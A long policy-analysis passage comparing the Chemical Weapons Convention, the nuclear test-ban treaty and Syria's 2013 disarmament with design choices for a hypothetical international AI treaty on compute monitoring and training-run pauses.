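Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature, and is the only one of the 165 signatories that has not ratified it. Myanmar, the last other signatory to ratify, did so in 2015, twenty-two years after signing. The convention has been in force since 1997 and had 193 parties by 2025. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor joined by then.

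As a signatory to the Chemical Weapons Convention, Israel attends the annual conference of the parties as an observer, where it can speak but takes no part in decisions. It has no obligation to declare chemical weapons or factories, and inspectors have no right to enter its territory. But unlike a party, it cannot demand a challenge inspection of a party, and it has no right to help under the convention if someone attacks it with chemical weapons.

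The convention also penalizes non-parties, including states that have signed but not ratified, by restricting trade with them. Since April 2000, parties have not been allowed to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or buy them from non-parties, with some exceptions for weak mixtures and consumer goods. These chemicals have some industrial uses but could also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both some inks and mustard gas. The restriction took effect three years after the convention did, so governments with chemical industries knew the date in advance and could ratify before it.

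Israel has accepted these costs for a quarter of a century. Its officials have generally explained the delay by pointing to neighbours that had chemical weapons or refused to join. Syria's accession in 2013, when it applied the treaty provisionally until it became a party, removed part of that explanation, but Israel did not follow. Egypt links its own refusal to Israel's absence from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments are waiting for each other over different weapons, and Israel's observer seat does nothing to break the deadlock.

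It is hard to say that the seat caused the delay, because Egypt never signed and has stayed outside just as long, and almost every other signatory ratified while enjoying the same privileges. The record suggests that signature usually leads to ratification, but observer rights and modest trade losses will not persuade a government that sees a security reason to hold back.

### A test ban that is not in force

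The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. By 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but it was still not in force. Article XIV requires ratification by 44 states, listed in an annex, that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Nine of those ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.

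The four treaties set very different conditions for starting.

| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Any 3 | China first, in November 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | 5, including 3 Council members | None by August 2026, according to Magliveras |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | 193 parties by 2025; in force since 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | 35 of the 44 by 2025 |

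A requirement for 44 named states gives each of them a veto. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would do so is

$$0.95^{44} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percent. Governments don't decide independently, and some of these had much less than a 95 percent chance, so the figure only illustrates how quickly a long list becomes an obstacle. The chemical weapons treaty went to the other extreme and could have started without any state that possessed chemical weapons. An AI treaty has a simpler choice, because few states can train frontier models. It could name the United States and China and require a modest number of others. Each would still have a veto, but no state without frontier developers would.

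In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, with a technical staff, to build the monitoring network that the treaty would need. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. More than 300 of the 337 facilities were ready by 2025. Signatories receive the data whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

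Each signatory also owes the Commission an annual contribution, and one that falls a year behind loses its vote. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it has been the largest contributor for most of the Commission's history. This partial membership requires much more of a state than Israel's seat at the chemical weapons conference does.

The network was little more than half built when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The explosion was small, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. North Korea had not signed the treaty and sent no data, so the network relied on stations outside the country.

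The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can order one until it enters into force. This is one of two large gaps left by provisional status. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting very small nuclear tests, which Russia denied. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect larger explosions and could not settle the matter, and neither country could request an inspection.

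A host state can also interrupt the data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile-testing range released radiation, and over the next few days several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed, but an arrangement that lets a state switch off its sensors after an accident can deprive other states of data when they most need it.

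Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to put itself in the same position as the United States. It remained a signatory, kept its seat on the Commission and said that it would continue to host the stations. So a comfortable halfway status can also attract states that were once fully committed. But if Russia's only choices had been full commitment and complete departure, it might have left and stopped hosting the stations.

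Even so, by the end of 2025 no signatory had openly carried out a nuclear explosion after signing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times, but none of the three had signed. The treaty explains only part of this restraint, because the United States and Russia had stopped testing before 1996, and states willing to sign presumably expected to do without tests.

### A seat in return for data

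For a signatory, the earlier inequality loses its penalty term, because a state with no deadline can't miss one. Staying outside pays as long as

$$g > B$$

where $g$ is now the gain from another month outside and $B$ the benefits kept for full members. WAICO may have a small $B$, but it asks so little that $g$ is small as well, so its signatories may well ratify without much pressure. An agency that banned frontier training runs would make $g$ very large for a few states. It could not afford to give those states its best benefits in advance.

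If such an agency set up a preparatory commission on the Vienna model and the state with forty data centres signed, the commission could install power meters at the five largest sites, practise counting chips and learn what normal operation looks like. If the treaty later entered into force, inspectors could start with working equipment and a record of past activity. This work would be useful even if ratification took years. The state would pay its share of the costs and see comparable data from other signatories.

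It would be better to tie a signatory's seat to its data than to prevent indefinite delay by having the seat expire after, say, five years without ratification. A five-year limit under the test-ban treaty would have removed the United States and China in 2001, along with their stations and much of the Commission's money. If a signatory's meters stopped transmitting for more than a few days without a technical explanation, it would automatically lose its vote and its access to other states' data until transmission resumed. It would get access to shared models, chips or a joint laboratory only after ratifying. An AI agency could announce the date of such restrictions in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its trade rule, but it would have to give much less notice than the Convention's several years.

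A host that switched off the monitoring equipment would do more damage to an AI agency than to the test-ban network. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre by its heat but can't tell training from ordinary use. The agency would therefore depend on equipment inside the building, and would need the host's continued consent to keep it running.

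The meters would not stop the run either. Most of the test ban's nuclear-armed signatories had already given up testing, so the Commission could spend decades building its network with few tests in the meantime. Frontier developers, however, train new models constantly, and a signatory with six months left on a run would have its model long before most treaties enter into force. Provisional monitoring would therefore need an explicit pause on large runs from the day of signature. Some states would refuse to sign on those terms. The agency could still offer them observer status in return for data, but should not count them as having accepted the ban.

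## The Chemical Weapons Convention: ten-year deadlines that took twenty-six years

Israel stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention as an observer. The United States and Russia joined as full parties in 1997, although they owned about 68,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them, more than nine-tenths of all that members have declared. The treaty gave them ten years to destroy the weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, which makes this one of the longest cases of powerful states joining first and complying later.

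### Freeze first, destroy later

The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to carry out inspections. The convention's ten-year deadline applies only to destruction, and everything else is due much sooner. A new party has 30 days to declare its weapons, including the location and inventory of every store, and submit a general plan for destroying them. It must then immediately admit inspectors to check the declaration, and it may not move the weapons except to a destruction plant. It must stop work at its chemical weapons factories at once and close them within 90 days, though it has until year ten to destroy the factories.

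The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the part of the verification annex that deals with stockpiles, lets a party carry out routine maintenance on its weapons but not modify them or replace the chemical inside. Inspectors may put seals on the stores. A party that was slow to destroy its weapons therefore kept the same ageing stockpile.

The annex divides weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Category 2 covers weapons based on other toxic chemicals, and Category 3 covers unfilled shells and equipment. Parties had five years to destroy Categories 2 and 3, and ten years to destroy Category 1, with three intermediate deadlines. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007), a conference paper for the treaty's tenth anniversary, traces how Russia's deadlines changed.

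| Share of Category 1 weapons destroyed | Date in the treaty | Russia's date after extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 29 April 2000 | 2003 |
| 20 percent | 29 April 2002 | 29 April 2007 |
| 45 percent | 29 April 2004 | 31 December 2009 |
| 100 percent | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 |

The schedule left most of the destruction to the last three years. A party had to destroy an average of a third of a percent of its stockpile a year in the first three years, but more than 18 percent a year in the last three. One reason was that each owner first had to build and test a destruction plant, because the convention forbade dumping weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. The annex also mentions the parties' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period", because no owner wanted to disarm well ahead of a rival. The drawback was that a party could be on schedule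 after seven years with more than half its weapons intact.

Each owner pays for destroying its own weapons and for the inspections. According to Kelle, this led to a dispute in the OPCW's governing bodies that lasted more than a year, over how to calculate an inspector's daily salary. The large possessor states wanted to divide the annual salary by 365 days. Other members wanted to divide it by the number of working days, which would have made the daily charge about two-thirds higher, assuming 220 working days. The possessor states prevailed, but Kelle considers the sums almost negligible beside the cost of destruction. An AI agency that plans to charge members for inspections should settle the formula before it opens.

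### Extensions with a ceiling

A party that expected to miss a milestone had to apply for an extension at least 180 days in advance. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council made a recommendation, and the Conference of all the parties decided. An extension moved only that milestone, so the party still had to catch up by the next.

Extending the final deadline involved the same two bodies, but the application requirements were stricter. The party had to apply by the end of the ninth year, explain the delay, specify how much time it wanted and submit a detailed plan. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary" and could not go beyond 15 years after the treaty's entry into force (29 April 2012). During the extension, the party had to report to the Council every 90 days.

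These rules failed because the largest owners needed more time than the ceiling allowed. In December 2006 the Conference gave the United States and Russia the maximum extension of five years. According to OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006), the extension did not change the American obligation to finish within 15 years. But the United States had already said in its application that it did not expect to meet the 2012 date. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended* reported at the time that American officials expected to finish in 2023, and that estimate proved correct.

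OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) describes a new condition of the extension, that Council representatives visit every relevant American and Russian plant at least once during that period, starting no later than 2008. Kelle foresaw that if either country missed the 2012 deadline by a few months, other members could also cite the visits as evidence that it had done everything possible. The delays lasted for years, but the members were almost as forgiving as Kelle had expected them to be about a short one.

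### States that joined late

The ten years ran from April 1997 for every state, whenever it joined. Libya, which joined in early 2004, had little more than three years left. Albania had been a member from the start but acknowledged only in 2003 that it had chemical weapons, which left it four years. Both needed extensions of the milestones, some of which had already passed.

The convention sets no destruction deadline for a state that joins after the ten-year period. The state must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the inspection procedures. Iraq came under this rule. It declared an unknown quantity of weapons sealed inside two bunkers at Muthanna that coalition aircraft had bombed in the 1991 Gulf War. It had not begun to destroy them by the end of 2011, but it was not in breach because it had no deadline.

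In principle, the late-joiner rule gave states a reason to wait. A state that joined in 2006 had to finish by 2007 or apply for more time, while one that joined in 2008 had no fixed deadline. In practice, the Council could be as strict as it liked, and in 2013 it gave Syria only months. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for latecomers, but it should cap the time that the agency may allow. Otherwise, a state with good connections on the council might get terms as lenient as Iraq's without facing a problem as difficult as Iraq's ruined bunkers.

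### Six records

The original deadline was the same for the six states in the table, and none of them met it.

| State | Declared stock (tonnes) | Original deadline | Extended deadline | Finished | Compared with original deadline | Compared with last extended deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | 29 April 2007 | None | July 2007 | 2 months late | No extension |
| South Korea | about 600 | 29 April 2007 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 | 1 year 2 months late | 5 months early |
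| India | about 1,000 | 29 April 2007 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 | 1 year 11 months late | 1 month early |
| Libya | about 1,400 | 29 April 2007 | 31 December 2010, later 29 April 2012 | November 2017 | 10 years 7 months late | 5 years 7 months late |
| Russia | about 40,000 | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 | September 2017 | 10 years 5 months late | 5 years 5 months late |
| United States | about 28,000 | 29 April 2007 | 29 April 2012 | July 2023 | 16 years 2 months late | 11 years 2 months late |

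The figures for India and South Korea are Kelle's. Asada cites an estimate of about 2,000 tonnes each in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2014), but Kelle's lower figures fit better with the OPCW's total of roughly 71,000 tonnes for all members. For Libya, the table uses Asada's figure because Kelle's, only 23.62 tonnes, seems to leave out the Category 2 chemicals that made up most of the country's stock.

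South Korea and India used the extension rule as its drafters intended. Each asked for a limited extension and finished within it. The OPCW's decisions identify South Korea only as "a State Party". India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says India finished well before the scheduled time, but it beat its extended deadline by only about a month. A state with a moderate stock and a working plant could plan its final two years accurately, whereas the United States and Russia had no date they could meet.

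Albania missed its deadline mostly through bad luck. Its incinerator reportedly burned out, and two days before the deadline it told the Council that it would be late. It never applied for an extension. The Conference would not meet again until late 2007, by which time Albania expected to have finished. According to Kelle, the Council had already found Albania in "technical non-compliance" that March and told it to fix this. Albania, with a stockpile of sixteen tonnes, thus received a blunter verdict than the United States or Russia would in 2011.

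### The United States: permits, neighbours and a change of method

The United States was richer than the other owners and had started earlier. In 1985, well before the convention existed, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile. But Congress also forbade the army to move the weapons across state lines, so each depot needed its own plant, with permits from that state's authorities.

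The army preferred incineration, but many people living near the depots opposed burning nerve agent there. In 1996 Congress halted plans for incinerators at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky, until the army had tested alternatives. Both sites eventually used chemical neutralisation, but their main plants did not start work until 2016 and 2019, years after the treaty's final deadline. Technical faults caused more delay elsewhere. The Arms Control Association reported fires and unexpected heavy-metal contamination at destruction sites, and a lack of funds at Pueblo and Blue Grass.

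In November 2011 the American ambassador to the OPCW, Robert Mikulak, told the other members that the United States had destroyed more than 89 percent of its Category 1 weapons, at a cost of about 23.7 billion dollars. That was nearly a million dollars a tonne. Mikulak (2011), in *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties*, also claimed that the United States had met the milestones of 1, 20 and 45 percent, but it met the 45 percent milestone only under an extended deadline. According to Kelle, it had destroyed only a little over 40 percent by late 2006, more than two years after the treaty's deadline for 45 percent.

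At the end of 2011, about a tenth of the American stock, some 2,800 tonnes, remained. Destroying it took another eleven and a half years. The Blue Grass plant destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

Chip consolidation under an AI treaty could face some of the same problems. A government that has to move thousands of chips into a new building will need planning permission, a power connection and perhaps local residents' consent.

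### Russia: too little money, then faster progress

Russia inherited the largest stockpile when its government was nearly bankrupt. It had to destroy 1 percent, or about 400 tonnes, by April 2000, but it had not begun by then. It had asked for more time in November 1999, citing economic difficulties.

Foreign governments paid part of the cost of destroying Russia's chemical weapons. The United States contributed through its programme for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons. In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, promised to raise up to 20 billion dollars over ten years for a wider set of disarmament projects. The United States attached conditions to its money. Kelle reports that in 2001 Russia rewrote its destruction plan partly to satisfy the US Congress, which had suspended American contributions. The new plan already assumed completion in 2012,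 five years after the treaty's deadline.

Progress was slow even then. Russia had destroyed less than 3 percent by April 2006, according to the Arms Control Association, but about 16 percent by late that year, according to Kelle. Part of this jump may have come from how Russia counted destroyed weapons. It destroyed them in two phases and preferred to count them after the first, but under its agreements with the OPCW they counted only after the second. Other members seemed willing to accept the Russian method, which helped Russia meet its revised date for 20 percent. In return, Russia accepted inspection of the second phase. An AI agency could face similar disputes unless its treaty defines exactly when a chip counts as registered or a data centre as monitored.

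Russia destroyed its stockpile faster once more plants were running. In 2011 it destroyed about 4,000 tonnes, leaving about 16,000. At that rate it would have finished at the end of 2015, and in 2012 it promised the OPCW that it would finish by then. It finished 21 months late.

### Libya: a broken heater and a war

Libya began destroying its mustard gas in October 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline* reports that a heating unit in the plant failed the following February, at about the time an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi's government began, and that a United Nations embargo then blocked delivery of the replacement part. When the work stopped, Libya had destroyed about half of its Category 1 weapons and 40 percent of its Category 2 chemicals.

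The war also exposed a more serious problem. In November 2011 the new government declared chemical weapons materials at two sites that Gaddafi's officials had never disclosed. Inspectors had been checking Libya's declared stocks since 2004 without finding the undeclared materials. Libya resumed destroying its stocks in 2013 and finished the mustard gas the next year. In 2016 other governments helped ship the remaining chemicals out of the country, and a plant in Germany destroyed the last of them in November 2017.

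Libya's missed deadline probably deserved more patience than the others, since a penalty could not have supplied the spare part. There was less excuse for the hidden sites, which breached the duty to declare within 30 days, because a declaration requires no plant and very little money.

### The decision of December 2011

By 2010 the OPCW's members knew that the two largest owners of chemical weapons would miss the final deadline, and they spent about two years negotiating a response. The treaty allowed no further extension. They could have tried to change the treaty, though the 2010 Conference had warned against rewriting it, or used Article XII, which lets the Conference restrict or suspend a party's rights.

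They did neither. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), also known as C-16/DEC.11, left the deadline where it was and set out what would happen if Libya, Russia or the United States missed it:

- Each country had to finish "in the shortest time possible", at its own expense and under inspection.
- Each had to submit a detailed plan, with the quantities for each year and a planned completion date.
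- Each had to report and give a closed briefing at every regular session of the Executive Council, explaining what it was doing to speed up the work.
- The head of the OPCW had to report separately, using the inspectors' own information.
- The Conference had to review progress every year, and the periodic review conferences had to examine it in more depth.
- Council delegations would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years, and Libya every two years. They would see destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

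The Council had to meet immediately after the deadline. If the head of the OPCW reported that stocks remained, the measures would take effect without another vote, so the three countries couldn't delay the start of the reporting even if they delayed destruction.

The decision refers to an "inability" to meet the deadline, for reasons unrelated to the three countries' commitment to the treaty, and never calls a missed deadline a violation or non-compliance. It also sets no new deadline. The countries chose their own planned completion dates, and the Council was only to consider and note them. In 2012 Russia chose December 2015, Libya December 2016 and the United States September 2023. Only the United States, which had chosen the latest date, met its own target.

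The Conference, which normally works by consensus, adopted the decision by 101 votes to 1. OPCW (2011) counted 131 parties at the meeting, so around 29 voted neither way. Iran voted against because it wanted the Conference to recognise the situation as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a very short period for the remaining work and hold a special conference to review progress. Its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia, which had much more left to destroy than the United States. Mikulak dismissed the speech as a "political rant".

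Sergey Batsanov, who led the Soviet and later Russian delegation in the treaty negotiations, told the Arms Control Association that Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons. That is plausible, but it doesn't make Iran's legal point wrong, since the treaty set a final date and three parties were about to miss it.

The late members also kept their privileges. The same Conference elected Libya and Russia to the Executive Council, where they would help to supervise their own delay. Their two-year terms began on 12 May 2012, thirteen days after the deadline.

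### An informal procedure for non-compliance

Asada, who took part in the last eighteen months of the treaty negotiations, argues that the members had invented an informal non-compliance procedure. Environmental treaties often have formal ones, which aim mainly to bring a party back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. Under several of them, a party can report that it expects to fail. The United States and Russia had similarly told the OPCW, well before the April 2012 deadline, that they expected to miss it. Asada recalls no discussion of such a procedure during the negotiations and suggests that the drafters may have thought the extension rules were enough.

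The decision's legal basis was not obvious. Article XII lets the Conference suspend a party's rights if the Executive Council has asked the party to correct a problem within a set time and the party has not done so. The Council had made no such request and did not consider Article XII workable. Asada therefore looks to the Conference's general power under Article VIII to take decisions on any matter within the treaty's scope. The Conference had relied on the same power in 2002 to dismiss the OPCW's first head. An international tribunal later set the dismissal aside because he had not had a fair hearing, but it accepted that the Conference's powers were broad.

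There was also a dispute about who may declare a breach. In its analysis of the treaty for the Senate, the US State Department had argued that the Council could address concerns about compliance but could not decide whether a violation had occurred, and that each party had to decide this for itself. Asada notes that the wording of a related article was a compromise and could support either interpretation. In 2011 this ambiguity suited most members, who preferred not to answer the question.

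Asada considers a possible legal defence for the American delays in destroying chemical weapons. The convention requires parties to give the highest priority to public safety and the environment during destruction, and many of the delays arose from doing so. He doubts that this duty overrides the deadline. The United States did not explicitly rely on this defence in 2011, and the defence would not have covered Russia or Libya.

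The OPCW's procedure offered little help compared with the environmental ones. The convention provides assistance to parties facing a chemical attack, but not to those that have fallen behind in destroying their weapons, and the 2011 decision restated that owners must pay for destruction. The Council did urge members in March 2012 to assist Libya. Russia received foreign aid through separate agreements between governments.

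### Missed without penalty, finished under inspection

One reading of this history is that the deadline bound only members too weak to ignore it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) praises the convention for treating all its members equally, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons for an interim period. All members did have the same duty to destroy their weapons, but that duty was enforced less equally. The Council had found Albania non-compliant. The United States and Russia missed the original deadline and then the last one the treaty permitted, but kept their votes throughout.

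The results can also support the opposite reading. According to the OPCW, inspectors had verified the destruction of 51,505 tonnes, or 72 percent of all declared stocks, by the end of 2011. The rest had been destroyed by the end of 2023. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW successfully managed a range of cases in which members fell short, with responses from informal clarification to technical help. If the members had suspended American and Russian rights in 2012, inspectors might have lost access to the last weapons without any gain in destruction capacity.

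The results deserve more weight, but inspectors verified the destruction of declared weapons only. Libya had concealed two sites for seven years. In March 2018, six months after Russia declared its stockpile destroyed, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention was good at eliminating declared weapons, but its long reporting process was much less useful against a government that concealed some of them.

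The treaty also probably does not explain the whole result. The United States had decided to destroy most of its stock before it joined, and the old weapons had little military value to either country. In the inequality introduced earlier, the penalty for delay and the benefits lost by late members were both zero, so any real gain from waiting would have justified waiting longer. The gain was small. Waiting postponed a large bill, which mattered to Russia in the 1990s, but the owner still had to guard ageing weapons that it could not improve or use. Downs and colleagues would probably class this as one of the easier commitments for states to keep.

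### What an AI agency could copy

The convention's early freeze on production is its most useful part. Owners had ten years to destroy existing weapons, but they had to stop production immediately and close their factories within 90 days. A training run is a form of production, so the factory rule is the closest precedent for the state with six months left on its run. The ten-year period for destroying weapons does not justify letting that run continue.

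The stockpile deadlines are a better model for dismantling excess data centres or moving chips out of small sites, provided the chips stay switched off or under supervision until then. But the largest share should come first. The convention required 1 percent first because the destruction plants did not yet exist. A few large sites hold most AI chips and already have buildings and staff, so the first milestone could cover more than half of a state's computing capacity.

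An AI agency could also copy the automatic start of the 2011 measures. A factual report from the inspectors triggered them, and no late member could vote to block it. But the OPCW's members devised the measures only fourteen years after the treaty began, when the largest owners of chemical weapons were already certain to need them. Negotiators of an AI treaty could include similar measures before anyone knows which members will be late. They should also bar a late member from the agency's council until it has finished, which the OPCW's members did not do.

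Foreign aid would help some states with registers and inspections, as it helped Russia destroy its chemical weapons. It would work best if donors could withhold it, as the US Congress did, and if it paid for tasks that inspectors could count.

Such delays would be much harder to tolerate under an AI agreement. Destruction under the convention took about 2.6 times as long as the ten-year deadline allowed. If work under the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline overran by the same factor, it would take about 314 days. With task lengths doubling every four months, the leading systems would by then be handling tasks about six times as long as when the state joined. A government can also use a legacy model every day during the delay, whereas old shells lie unused while their owner waits for a permit.

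For the same reason, a final deadline for extensions needs a consequence. The convention set a final deadline but had no rule for states that missed it. An AI treaty could require unregistered clusters to be powered off from that date, and the state could then take as long as it liked to finish the paperwork.

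## Syria in 2013: provisional application and a nine-month destruction schedule

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention sixteen years after it took effect, so the OPCW's Executive Council set its destruction schedule under the rule for late joiners, and gave it nine months. Ships carried the last of Syria's declared chemicals out of the country within that time, but in 2026 inspectors were still finding bombs that Syria had never declared.

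### From the attack to accession in 24 days

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. *UN Security Council agrees to rid Syria of chemical weapons* (UN News, 2013) reported hundreds of deaths, while *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) cites an estimate of 1,400. President Obama blamed the Syrian government, threatened air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them. Russia, Syria's ally, instead proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons.

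Syria accepted under pressure that few states joining a treaty will ever face. On 12 September it told the United Nations that it intended to apply the convention provisionally. Two days later it deposited its instrument of accession, and the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's weapons by mid-2014. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become "an enormous liability" to Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, because he could avoid the strikes only by giving them up.

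### What provisional application added

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds a new party 30 days after it deposits its instrument of accession, which for Syria meant 14 October. Syria took on its duties immediately by declaring that it would apply the convention provisionally. The convention has no clause allowing this, so the legal basis was weak. The depositary told all the parties about Syria's declaration, and the Council went ahead because none objected. An AI treaty should explicitly allow provisional application, because a rival among the parties might object to an applicant's declaration.

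The extra month allowed destruction to begin before the treaty formally entered into force for Syria. On 19 September Syria sent the OPCW a list of its chemicals, munitions and sites. The Council then invited Syria, which was not yet a party, to the 27 September meeting where the Council adopted the timetable. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and Syrian workers began destroying equipment under their supervision on 6 October. Syria submitted its full declaration on 23 October, three weeks before the ordinary deadline of 13 November.

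Syria could not get out of the destruction schedule in the usual way, by ending provisional application, because Security Council Resolution 2118 also made compliance an obligation under the UN Charter. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on the same day as the OPCW's decision. According to UN (2013), it also agreed to impose measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. Each measure would still have needed a new vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

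### Equipment first, then removal

On 27 September, OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set the outer limits of the destruction schedule. Seven weeks later, OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) specified the stages.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Begin inspections | 1 October 2013 | Began on 1 October |
| Submit the full declaration | 27 October 2013 | Submitted on 23 October |
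| Destroy equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions | 1 November 2013 | Done by 31 October at the sites inspectors had reached |
| Remove mustard agent and the main nerve-agent ingredients from Syria | 31 December 2013 | First shipment on 7 January 2014 |
| Remove almost all other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Last shipment of any kind on 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the most dangerous chemicals abroad | 31 March 2014 | Work aboard an American ship ended in August 2014 |
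| Destroy the other chemicals abroad | 30 June 2014 | Finished in January 2016 |
| Destroy the production facilities | In stages, 15 December 2013 to 15 March 2014 | Last ones destroyed in 2018 |

Declared production ended within five weeks because the equipment was destroyed first, which took little more than cutting tools and heavy vehicles. Destroying the chemicals required special plants, which nobody could build quickly in a country at war. Syria itself argued that the chemicals would have to be destroyed abroad to meet the Council's dates.

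Removal also made delays in destruction less dangerous. Syria still legally owned the chemicals after they left the country, but it no longer possessed or controlled them. Destruction abroad finished eighteen months late, but this delay was of no military use to Assad. Delays inside Syria mattered more, because his forces could use any chemicals still there or rebels might capture them.

By 5 February 2014, the deadline for removing nearly all of its chemicals, Syria had shipped less than a tenth of them. It blamed the fighting along the roads to the port of Latakia, while American officials accused it of stalling. Syria then promised to finish by 27 April, and by that date about 92 percent of the chemicals had left the country or been destroyed there. The rest were at a single site near Damascus that Syria said it could not reach safely. They left on 23 June, almost six months after the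 first removal deadline and four and a half months after the second, and Syria faced no sanctions or air strikes for the delay.

The rules for extensions were stricter for work inside Syria than for work abroad. If a plant abroad fell behind, the OPCW's Director-General could propose a new date for the Council's approval. Work in Syria had one scheduled review, in early December, and the Council had to meet within 24 hours if the Director-General reported a delay. He also had to report every month. Shipments still ran late, but the frequent reporting made delays hard to miss.

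Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all destroyed by January 2016. The American ship Cape Ray neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States handled most of the rest. Libya had declared a similar amount and took nearly fourteen years after joining to destroy it. Outside help explains much of the difference. Syria said it could not afford the destruction work abroad, and other governments and the European Union gave more than 48 million euros to a trust fund to pay for it.

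### What Syria left out

Chemical attacks continued while the ships were loading. United Nations and OPCW investigators blamed government forces for a chlorine attack on the town of Talmenes in April 2014. A state can legally keep chlorine, which has many civilian uses, as long as it does not intend to use it as a weapon. The use of sarin was stronger evidence that Syria's declaration had been false. Investigators concluded that government aircraft had dropped sarin on Ltamenah in March 2017 and on Khan Shaykhun that April, three years after Syria was supposed to have given up everything needed to make it. Syria and Russia denied the findings. The United States launched air strikes after Khan Shaykhun, and again after a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018.

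The OPCW had been questioning the declaration since 2014. Its staff raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information that over 100 others might have been involved. Some of those may be irrelevant, but even if only a quarter were relevant, Syria would have left out about half of its sites.

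In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation (OPCW, 2025). This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights. Members had declined to use the same power against the United States and Russia when they missed their destruction deadlines. That decision is defensible because neither country was using the weapons it was late in destroying.

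The suspension came seven and a half years after Syria joined and had little visible effect. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic". A government that had already endured air strikes was unlikely to open its secret sites to regain its vote at the OPCW.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met the new authorities in Damascus and called the visit "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues's *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The new government gave them access and let them interview people who had worked on the weapons programme. By June 2026 it had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

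Even with a willing government, the work has been slow. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. They had to leave Syria in March, after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. After returning, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in May. According to Fenix Insight, a monitoring website, Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013.

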